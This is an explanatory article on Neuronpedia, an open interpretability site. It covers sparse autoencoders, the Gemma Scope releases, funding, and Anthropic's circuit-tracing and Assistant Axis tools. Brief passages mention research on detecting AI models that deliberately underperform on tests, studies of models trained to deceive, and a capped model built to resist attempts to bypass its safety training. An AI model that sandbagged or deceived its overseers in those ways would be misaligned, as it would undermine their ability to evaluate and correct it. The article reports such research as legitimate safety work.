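# Neuronpedia's relations with MATS, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and independent interpretability researchers

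## How Neuronpedia began and what Joseph Bloom and MATS brought to it

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. A visitor can pick a model, type a sentence and see which of the model's internal components respond to it, or turn one component up or down and watch the output change. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023, and a small nonprofit called Decode Research now runs it. In 2026, visitors could search more than 50 million components from models by Google, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and others.

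Most of this material comes from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the open research group EleutherAI, university labs and independent researchers rather than from Lin's team. They use the site to let other people explore their results. The arrangement took shape in early 2024, when Lin came across the work of Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher then in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Bloom had trained a set of sparse autoencoders, the tool behind a large share of the site's pages today.

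### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers and passes a list of 768 numbers per token from one layer to the next. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own result, so the list is a running total of what the model has computed.

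Examining what makes each neuron, or individual unit, in a layer respond mostly gives disappointing results, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that the model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the layer's whole list of activations, and that it uses far more directions than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to find such directions. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction is called a feature.

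Three lines of algebra describe a basic SAE:

> f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

> x̂ = Df + b

> L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned list b from x, multiplies the result by a learned matrix E and adds a learned list of offsets c. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The output, f, has m entries, each measuring how strongly one feature is present. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies f by another learned matrix, D, and adds b back to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. Column i of D is the direction for feature i.

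Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss L small on average over many tokens. L adds the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂, to the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. If λ is near zero, the SAE can reconstruct x well using hundreds of features at once, too many for anyone to interpret, but if λ is too high, the SAE switches off so many features that x̂ no longer resembles x.

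No term in L measures whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that sparse features will tend to match single concepts, but someone has to look at the features afterwards to find out whether they do. A website is useful for this because there are tens of thousands of features per layer.

### The 2023 game

Before he turned to SAEs, Lin built a reference work for GPT-2 Small's neurons in the summer of 2023 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). He combined data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team with data from Neuroscope, researcher Neel Nanda's catalogue of the texts that most activate each neuron. William Saunders gave him informal advice.

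OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron, but many of these explanations were poor. Lin thought people might do better, so he turned the task into a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. A player looked at the texts that activated a neuron, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, which OpenAI's code scored automatically. Scoring each explanation cost about $0.24. Lin paid for this himself at first and limited players to three new explanations a day, which he later raised to ten.

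Players eventually submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's count half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the scoring often ignored context. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour word, the explanation "the word 'cat'" could outscore the correct one. A higher score than GPT-4's was therefore only some evidence of a better explanation.

By late 2023 the game included some SAE features from Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart, but only about 3,000 were usable. Lin had the interface and wanted more good features, but by his own account he lacked a research background.

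### Bloom's SAEs and the unrequested upload

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 SAEs on 2 February 2024, one for the residual stream at the entrance to each layer. Each had 24,576 features, 32 times the length of the list of numbers it rewrites. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of web text with λ set to 0.00008. He did the work in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors. Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, a site through which donors fund small projects, funded it.

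Each of these SAEs took Bloom three hours to train. A week earlier, a 50,000-feature SAE had taken him 20 hours. He first credited much of the improvement to "ghost gradients", an extra term in the loss that revives dead features, which never respond to anything. Within a day, a reader found an error in his code for it. Bloom reran the comparison and concluded that using fewer features accounted for part of the drop in dead ones, and that the SAEs were still quite good.

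On an average token, between 12 and 71 features were active, depending on the layer, which is few enough to read. To test the reconstruction, Bloom replaced the model's real activations with x̂ and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token. Its cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. One commenter thought the larger increases were substantial, about the same as the gap between models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters in another model family. Bloom accepted the point and suggested saying only that the scores were good compared with his previous results. Another researcher reran the evaluation for two layers and got much worse losses, though a separate attempt by Riggs got results closer to Bloom's. The features were worth browsing, but there was real doubt about how much of the model's computation they captured.

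Bloom could not easily give people a way to browse the features. He offered downloadable pages for every feature in two layers and for the first 5,000 features in a third. Without being asked, Lin computed activation data for about the first 3,000 features in each of the 12 layers and put them on Neuronpedia. He then told Bloom in a comment under the post, adding "I hope you don't mind". Because he did not know how Bloom wanted to be cited, he labelled the set RES-JB, for "residuals by Joseph Bloom", and the label is still in the web addresses.

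Bloom was delighted, and the two then uploaded the whole set. Twelve SAEs with 24,576 features each make 294,912 pages, which matches the figure of about 295,000 that Lin gave in an update on his Manifund profile.

### From game to research tool

Within weeks Lin had dropped the game. His Manifund funding appeal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, describes how he and Bloom divided the work. Lin did all the coding, design and operations, working more than 70 hours a week. Bloom used the site for his own research, told Lin what worked, helped decide what to build next and connected him with other interpretability researchers. Lin later credited Bloom's direction for the change of course.

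Bloom, who had trained in computational biology, also brought an idea of what such a site could be. He compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, which produces huge quantities of raw data about a system's parts. Those data become useful because everyone works from shared databases. In the comments on his post, Bloom raised a problem with the comparison. Biologists sequence the same sample many times and expect the same result, but nobody had yet shown that separately trained SAEs on one model find very similar features, and he wanted to see that evidence.

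Neuronpedia relaunched on 25 March 2024, while Bloom was still in MATS under Nanda. It then hosted over 600,000 feature pages, all for GPT-2 Small. Bloom's SAEs accounted for nearly half. The rest came from Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, who had trained SAEs on the outputs of the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. Lin and Bloom said they expected to build things that would turn out useless or quickly go out of date. They described themselves as only cautiously optimistic about SAEs, and hoped that if the method was bad, the site would help people find out sooner.

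Neuronpedia eventually brought neurons back, adding 8.6 million from nine models in November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

### What a feature dashboard shows

The page for a single feature is a feature dashboard. Anthropic designed the original dashboard to present its own SAEs. Callum McDougall, an independent developer of interpretability tools, reproduced the design as open-source software called SAE-Vis, which Bloom used for his February release. Neuronpedia also used SAE-Vis, storing the output in a database and giving each feature a permanent address.

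Producing a dashboard takes several steps:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record, for every token, how strongly the feature responds (the entry fᵢ in the equations above).
2. Keep the passages with the strongest responses and highlight the tokens responsible.
3. Calculate how often the feature responds at all. Bloom treated features active on more than one token in 100 as suspect, since they help reconstruction but seldom make sense to a reader.
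4. Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. This gives the words that the feature makes more or less likely. One of Bloom's features, for example, promotes the first names of presidents.

Steps 1 to 4 produce a fixed page. Neuronpedia's main addition was to let people test a feature on new text. Lin and Bloom demonstrated this with feature 21474 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, whose strongest examples suggested a connection to *Star Wars*. They typed in a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. A server ran GPT-2 on it, passed the layer 9 activations through Bloom's encoder and returned the feature's value at each token. The feature responded to the names.

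Tests like this matter because the strongest examples can mislead. A feature might respond most to *Star Wars* and more weakly to science fiction in general, and a page of top examples would not show the weaker response. The Obi-Wan sentence does not rule that out. A sentence about another space saga would be a better check, and anyone can run it in a few seconds with live testing.

Users could also enter a sentence and search all of Bloom's roughly 300,000 features for the ones that responded most to it. They could collect features into lists, comment on them and link to them. Language models wrote short descriptions of the features, but Lin and Bloom admitted these descriptions were "not currently amazing".

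### Decode Research and its staff

Lin and Bloom's collaboration became an organisation, Decode Research, around the middle of 2024. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode builds and operates Neuronpedia, and Decode's fiscal sponsor is Ashgro, a charity that receives grants on behalf of small projects. The early team was Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges, according to a funding request on Manifund. Decode also maintains SAELens, a software library that Bloom wrote for training and loading SAEs.

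Bloom left for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, but the date is uncertain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still listed him at Decode in January 2025, though affiliations on papers are often out of date. By July 2025 he was publishing from the institute, where he now leads work on model transparency, which studies whether people can monitor and audit AI systems and detect when a system deliberately underperforms on tests.

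Tigges left too. Nanda regretted this because he regarded Tigges as the main person at Decode with a research background, and he encouraged David Chanin to apply for funding to get involved. Nanda wrote on Manifund that he expected Chanin's research expertise to complement Lin's engineering. Chanin had already worked with Bloom on feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to respond in cases that a more specific feature has taken over, and GitHub's *SAE Lens* (2024) lists both as maintainers of the library. Chanin has since contributed SAEs for several newer models to Neuronpedia, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

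Joseph Bloom was in MATS's 5.0 cohort, which ran in winter 2023–24, according to both his MATS profile and his own post from the time. Yet MATS also credits an unnamed member of its Summer 2024 cohort with co-founding Decode. The same passage appears on Bloom's profile, so MATS probably means Bloom and has listed the achievement under the season when Decode appeared. It could conceivably mean Tigges, if MATS counts him as a founder.

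### Nanda's roles and the funders

Nanda was involved in nearly every stage of this history. The first version of the site used his Neuroscope data, and he mentored Bloom in MATS. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which later published its own SAEs through Neuronpedia. He is also a regrantor on Manifund, which gives him a charitable budget to distribute. In 2025 he gave $6,800 from that budget for SAELens and other Decode projects, according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda* profile. He also prompted Decode to request money for dashboards of DeepMind's Gemma models.

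This works well because Nanda knows what interpretability researchers need and can act on it quickly. But it also means one person can spot a gap, invite someone to fill it and approve the payment with little outside review. The sum here is small, and Nanda was open about inviting Chanin. The money was not Google's, so these grants don't show how much DeepMind itself supports the site.

Larger sums came from elsewhere, though several funders have not attached a public figure to their support.

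| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Austin Chen, through Manifund (2023) | $2,500 | Work already done on the game |
| "EV", probably Effective Ventures (2023) | $25,000 | Short-term support for the game |
| Long-Term Future Fund (2024) | One year of funding, no figure given | The relaunched site |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024) | $133,000 recommended | General support of Decode |
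| Neel Nanda, through Manifund (2025) | $6,800 | SAELens and other Decode projects |
| Open Philanthropy, AISTOF and Anthropic | No figure given | Listed as supporters of Neuronpedia |

Chen's grant rewarded a working demo, and Chen estimated that the engineering would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the market. By 9 February 2024 Lin had spent all the early money and was paying the bills himself. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, about $90,000 of it for taxes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, then provided funding. It had already supported SAE research by Cunningham, whose features had appeared in Lin's game (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

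The $133,000 figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which says that some recommended grants might not go through. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors. Anthropic's entry is the least clear, since a company can support a site like this with cash, engineering time or both.

### Whether MATS itself was a partner

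MATS gave Bloom mentors and a group of peers working on the same problems. He thanked two of those peers, Ben Wu and Andy Arditi, for their feedback, and Arditi later published his own SAEs on Neuronpedia. MATS contributed to the site in these ways, but Bloom credited other funders with paying for his SAEs, and Lin, who had no connection to the programme, decided to host them.

The public sources most likely to mention a formal agreement between MATS and Neuronpedia do not mention one. Neuronpedia does not name MATS among its supporters, and Lin's 2025 acknowledgements thank Bloom and Nanda personally without mentioning the programme. Lin's funding appeal puts "MATS" in brackets after Bloom's name, as an affiliation. MATS says that one of its fellows went on to found Decode. Tallinn funded both organisations in the same 2024 round, with $639,000 recommended for MATS, but he also funded dozens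 of others. An unpublished arrangement is possible, but on the public evidence, the connection ran through Bloom and Nanda, and MATS as an institution was never a partner.

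## Google DeepMind and the two Gemma Scope releases

Unlike MATS, Google DeepMind has worked with Neuronpedia as an institution. Nanda's team there trains SAEs on Gemma, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download and run, and publishes the SAEs' weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Neuronpedia computes the dashboards, gets language models to describe the features, runs Gemma on its servers for live tests and builds a public demo. They have done this twice, for Gemma Scope in July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

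A researcher who can code could work with only DeepMind's half, but would start with millions of unlabelled directions and no quick way to find the relevant ones.

### The first Gemma Scope

Bloom's SAEs took three hours each to train, but covering every layer of a modern model costs far more than most researchers outside industry can afford. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a full set and released it for free in *Gemma Scope*.

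The set covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (the numbers are billions of parameters). At each layer the team trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately. The models have 26 and 42 layers, and the team trained two sizes of SAE at each of the three places in a layer, for a total of 408. A few more SAEs cover selected layers of the 27B model and of the 9B model's chat version. Together they have more than 30 million features, about 100 times as many as Bloom's set, though many probably overlap.

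Google DeepMind trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, compared with 300 million for each of Bloom's. The project used more than 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of Gemma's activations on disk, an amount Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Storing them was still much cheaper than running Gemma again for every new SAE.

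These SAEs differ from Bloom's in how they decide whether a feature is present. In his, ReLU lets through any positive score, however small. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold:

> fᵢ = zᵢ × H(zᵢ − θᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the encoder's raw score for feature i, and θᵢ is a positive threshold that the SAE learns in training. H equals 1 if the number in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one feature has a threshold of 0.5 and another has a threshold of 2:

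| Raw score z | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | JumpReLU, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A score of 1.2 switches on the first feature but not the second. Once a score passes the threshold, JumpReLU leaves it unchanged.

The sparsity penalty is different too. Bloom's loss added up the sizes of the activations, so shrinking even the correct ones reduced the penalty. Gemma Scope's loss counts the active features and multiplies the count by λ, so an activation of 2.3 adds the same penalty as one of 1.2. But a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to move the threshold during training. The team therefore used an approximate slope for scores very close to the threshold.

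Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the SAEs as Bloom had, by measuring how much worse the model predicted text from reconstructed activations. The residual-stream SAEs worsened predictions the most, probably because every later layer depends on the residual stream. The team acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

### What a visitor can do

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* demo (2024) introduces beginners to interpretability using Gemma 2 2B. Visitors can enter text to see which features activate, or search feature descriptions for a concept and open the matching dashboards.

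They can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. To strengthen one, the server adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at that layer as Gemma writes its reply. In an example DeepMind later gave, the model answered by default that it had no personal preferences, but said its favourite activity was plundering for treasure when a set of pirate features was switched on.

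Feature descriptions need checking against the example texts. GPT-4o mini wrote many of the early ones, according to *Making LLMs Explainable*, and newer models have added more. Neuronpedia shows three descriptions for feature 2450 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini described it as references to grants and research funding, Gemini 2.0 Flash as code snippets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as "grant, alter, Farr, infty". Someone who found this feature by searching for programming might steer with the wrong one.

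Google PAIR, a group that makes interactive explainers, also embedded the demo in an article on SAEs and invited readers to try steering.

### Who paid for the dashboards

DeepMind paid to train the SAEs, but it is less clear who paid to make them browsable. Decode planned 40 million dashboards with descriptions and had finished about 20% of them when it asked for money on Manifund. It planned to spend the whole grant on computing. Nanda, who had suggested the request, commented that he expected to fund at least part of it.

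The amount is not public. Decode called it "pre-agreed" in its request but gave no figure, and Nanda's list of donations on Manifund has no matching entry. He may have paid another way, or another funder may have paid instead. DeepMind could also have contributed. Neuronpedia does not name it as a supporter, but its list of supporters ends with "and others".

The first version of the request contained very little detail. Austin Chen, who had given Lin his first grant, supported it but asked for more transparency and for links to the finished dashboards. Lin apologised and explained that he had worried DeepMind might not want the details public, but had then realised that Gemma Scope was already public. He added the details and promised an update when the work was done, but more than a year later he had not posted one.

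There is no sign DeepMind had asked for secrecy. Lin was guessing at what a much larger partner would want, which suggests the two had not clearly agreed on what he could disclose. He also had reason to be careful, because DeepMind was supplying far more features than anyone else had.

Neuronpedia added dashboards for the three layers of Gemma 2 27B in November 2025, over a year after DeepMind released the SAEs. It announced them in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, along with new descriptions for selected layers of the smaller models.

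### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offered a demo "courtesy of Neuronpedia". DeepMind believes this second suite is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer at all five sizes |
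| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates what one of a model's layers computes, while an SAE only reconstructs the layer's activations. An SAE can show that a concept is present at a layer, but transcoders also let researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. DeepMind recommends transcoders for attribution graphs, the diagrams Anthropic developed to show how features influence one another.

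The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 fix a weakness in the first suite. DeepMind had trained the earlier chat SAEs on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, without any model replies. For Gemma Scope 2, it further trained every base-model SAE for the chat version of the model. It also changed the loss to discourage features that respond to too many tokens and to reduce feature absorption.

In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that visitors could browse more than 64 million features across 10 Gemma 3 models, counting base and chat versions separately. Some dashboards and descriptions were still missing. Google DeepMind's demo page was marked "Rolling Release", and Neuronpedia expected to finish the release by 14 February.

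The dashboards also came to require more computation. For a dashboard from the first suite, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in total. For a feature in Gemma 3 27B, it used 392,802 passages of 256 tokens, about 21 times as much text. Live testing was not available for every model at first, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page launched without it.

It is uncertain whether Neuronpedia ever finished. Chanin and colleagues had promised to cover the suite again in the next newsletter once everything was complete. That newsletter, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), came out in April but contained no such announcement, and neither did the four that followed from May to August. Some of the 27B chat model's features had descriptions by May, when *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and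 Chanin, 2026) compared one with the output of a newer method. But at some point in 2026, Neuronpedia still had no description for at least one transcoder feature in the 4B chat model. By November the site was featuring the suite on its home page, but it advertised only 50 million searchable features, fewer than Gemma Scope 2 alone contains. Either many of the suite's features are not searchable or nobody has updated the figure.

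### DeepMind's own results against SAEs

Nine months before Gemma Scope 2, the same DeepMind team published discouraging results about SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. Their task was detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The simple method was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer. It needs labelled examples and can learn accidental patterns in them. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to avoid this, because it would have to rely on recognisable concepts. Such a probe might then do better on unfamiliar prompts.

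They trained the probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

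The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the first Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

A single task cannot settle the matter. Smith and colleagues pointed out that harmful intent might not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. In an early version, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which also helped the linear probe.

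But other evidence came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote. It compared SAE probes with simple methods on many datasets, and the SAE probes rarely won. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in data about as well. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard for researchers to find convincing cases where SAEs beat the alternatives. They gave basic SAE research lower priority and turned to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

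Later work has added to the doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data built with known features.

### Why DeepMind released a larger suite anyway

The Google DeepMind team addressed the apparent contradiction in one sentence of *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, saying that it had lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs but still hoped these ones would be useful to others. In its official announcement, the company was far more enthusiastic. It called the suite a microscope, credited the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination and on secrets stored in a model, and did not mention the negative results.

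The two positions are compatible. Smith and colleagues had never recommended abandoning SAEs, and supplying existing tools is different from inventing better ones. Gemma Scope 2 also used some of their findings, including the extra training on chat data and the penalty on features that respond too often. However, neither announcement reported a new attempt at the harmful-intent task, so the case for the larger suite rested more on hoped-for benefits than on measured improvement.

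There is still a reasonable argument for sharing SAEs. They can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe works when researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for investigating mysterious behaviour. Simpler methods might do as well here too, but DeepMind has already trained the Gemma Scope SAEs and Neuronpedia has already described many of their features, so checking them takes little effort. Researchers who study other models can also use the features, by running a dataset through Gemma to look for accidental patterns before training another model on it.

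Researchers still use both suites. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compared newly trained SAEs with ones from the first suite, more than two years after its release. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 and several other sets to criticize transcoders, arguing that many of their features are "neurons in disguise" that largely copy units the model already had. This work depends mainly on DeepMind's weights, but Decode contributes through SAELens, which Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page recommends for loading them.

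DeepMind has not released a comparable suite for Gemma 4 through Neuronpedia. Chanin's SAEs only partly fill the gap. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed SAEs by Chanin that covered one layer in each of three Gemma 4 models.

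## Anthropic, from circuit tracing to later tools

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mostly given Neuronpedia interpretability methods and code for running them on other companies' models, whereas Google DeepMind has mostly given it trained SAEs and transcoders. Anthropic and Neuronpedia made their first joint release on 29 May 2025, when Anthropic published software for making attribution graphs.

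Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer software library, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Both were in the Anthropic Fellows programme, in which Anthropic staff mentor other researchers. Lin and Tigges built the web interface at Decode. Each of the first graphs on the site relied on a Google model, DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, Anthropic's method and Decode's servers.

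### Making an attribution graph

A feature dashboard can't show what made a feature active on a particular prompt, or whether the feature affected the answer. An attribution graph tries to show both. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the procedure:

1. Use transcoders in place of the model's MLPs, so that the graph contains features instead of neurons. Transcoders are never perfect, so the graph also has "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoders missed.
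2. Hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on this prompt, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
3. Calculate how much each feature directly added to every later feature and to the most likely next tokens.
4. Prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and connections that account for most of the influence on the output.
5. Group features that seem to do the same job into "supernodes" and label them. People do this by hand.

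Step 2 makes step 3 exact. Once attention and rescaling are fixed, a feature's score is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

> zₜ = cₜ + a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … + aₙwₙₜ

Here zₜ is the score of feature t before its activation function, and cₜ is a constant. Each a is the activation of an earlier feature (or 1 for an input token or error node), and each w is the amount that one unit of that activation adds to zₜ. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the connection between them has a weight of 2. One backward pass through the model gives all the connections into a feature, whereas some earlier methods had to switch off each feature in turn and rerun the model.

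The graph treats the model's attention as given, so it can show information arriving from the word "Dallas" but not why the model attended to that word. Two months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to explain this. Neuronpedia first offered graphs with attention features in April 2026, using work by another group, OpenMOSS.

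### The Dallas example

Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its graph contains features for Texas, for capitals and for outputting "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. But this is only a hypothesis, partly because a person grouped and labeled the features.

In August 2025 Neuronpedia let users test such hypotheses by steering features from the graph. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reported these results:

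| Change to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

All three changes fit the hypothesis. Without "capital", the model outputs the state instead of its capital, and it outputs New York's capital when "Texas" is replaced. If the Texas features were a by-product with no effect on the answer, changing them shouldn't swap one capital for another.

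Hanna and colleagues did a similar test. They found California features by making a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland. Then they multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

Lin called his results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof. One reason for caution is that a transcoder feature's activation can't normally be negative, so multiplying it by −4 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The test shows that the model can use these features to pick a capital, but not how much it relied on them in the ordinary run. The graph for a reworded prompt also had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The two-step explanation is therefore probably right but incomplete.

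### Early use and limits

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks. The total had passed 7,000 by early August, so much of the activity came right after the launch. Researchers could also upload graphs made with other software if the files used a format based on Anthropic's. EleutherAI and Goodfire, an interpretability company, both uploaded graphs this way.

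At first the site could make graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. In August 2025 it added Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Lin hoped people would compare this reasoning with what happened inside the model, but prompts could have at most 64 tokens, or a few sentences, which was too short for most written reasoning. Steering also did not work yet.

Lin promised to raise the cap soon. In August 2026, he wrote in *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) that faster software now allowed higher token limits across the site's tools, but he gave no new figure for Qwen3-4B. By then, Hanna had extended circuit-tracer to any model that works with Transformers, a widely used software library, and Neuronpedia had added graphs for Gemma 3.

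### The joint study of August 2025

Anthropic's researchers also spent a lot of time helping other groups implement the method correctly. This led to a joint study by 18 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, published on Neuronpedia (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*).

Much of it concerned which transcoders make the best graphs. Gemma Scope's are per-layer, with one for each MLP. Anthropic's original work used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. But the memory needed for its decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Storage is also a problem, since the activations for a billion tokens from a small Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes. Four teams split the work of building, training and comparing 11 designs.

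The main measure was the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that the graph traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. On 260 prompts for GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. Per-layer transcoders with a simple linear shortcut, an alternative that takes less compute, imitated the MLPs more accurately but did not produce better graphs for GPT-2. The teams also trained transcoders further so that the model's final predictions would change less when all of them were in place. This brought the predictions closer to the original model's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

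Lindsey and colleagues described several problems with attribution graphs. There is evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. But attribution graphs of addition showed a lookup table with features for particular combinations of numbers, apparently because the transcoders had broken up the helix. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. In many cases, the error nodes had so much influence that the researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

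Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they traced circuits using the neurons directly. If this holds for larger models, researchers could make graphs without training transcoders first.

### Assistant Axis and HeadVis

Anthropic and Neuronpedia released four more tools in 2026. The first, in January, was Assistant Axis, based on a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. Anthropic supplied the research and code, including a technique called activation capping, which limits how far the activations can drift from that character. Neuronpedia built a demo where users can chat with normal and capped versions of Llama 70B and compare their replies. The capped version is better at resisting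 flattery, harmful replies and attempts to bypass its safety training, but Chanin and colleagues warned that it was "not unbreakable" and invited people to try to break it.

In June, Neuronpedia added HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each determine which earlier tokens to take information from. Luger, Kamath and colleagues released the interface with their paper *HeadVis* (2026), along with instructions for connecting it to a model, but left others to write the software that computes the data. Neuronpedia wrote this software and computed the data for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. It also gave every head its own page and made the data downloadable.

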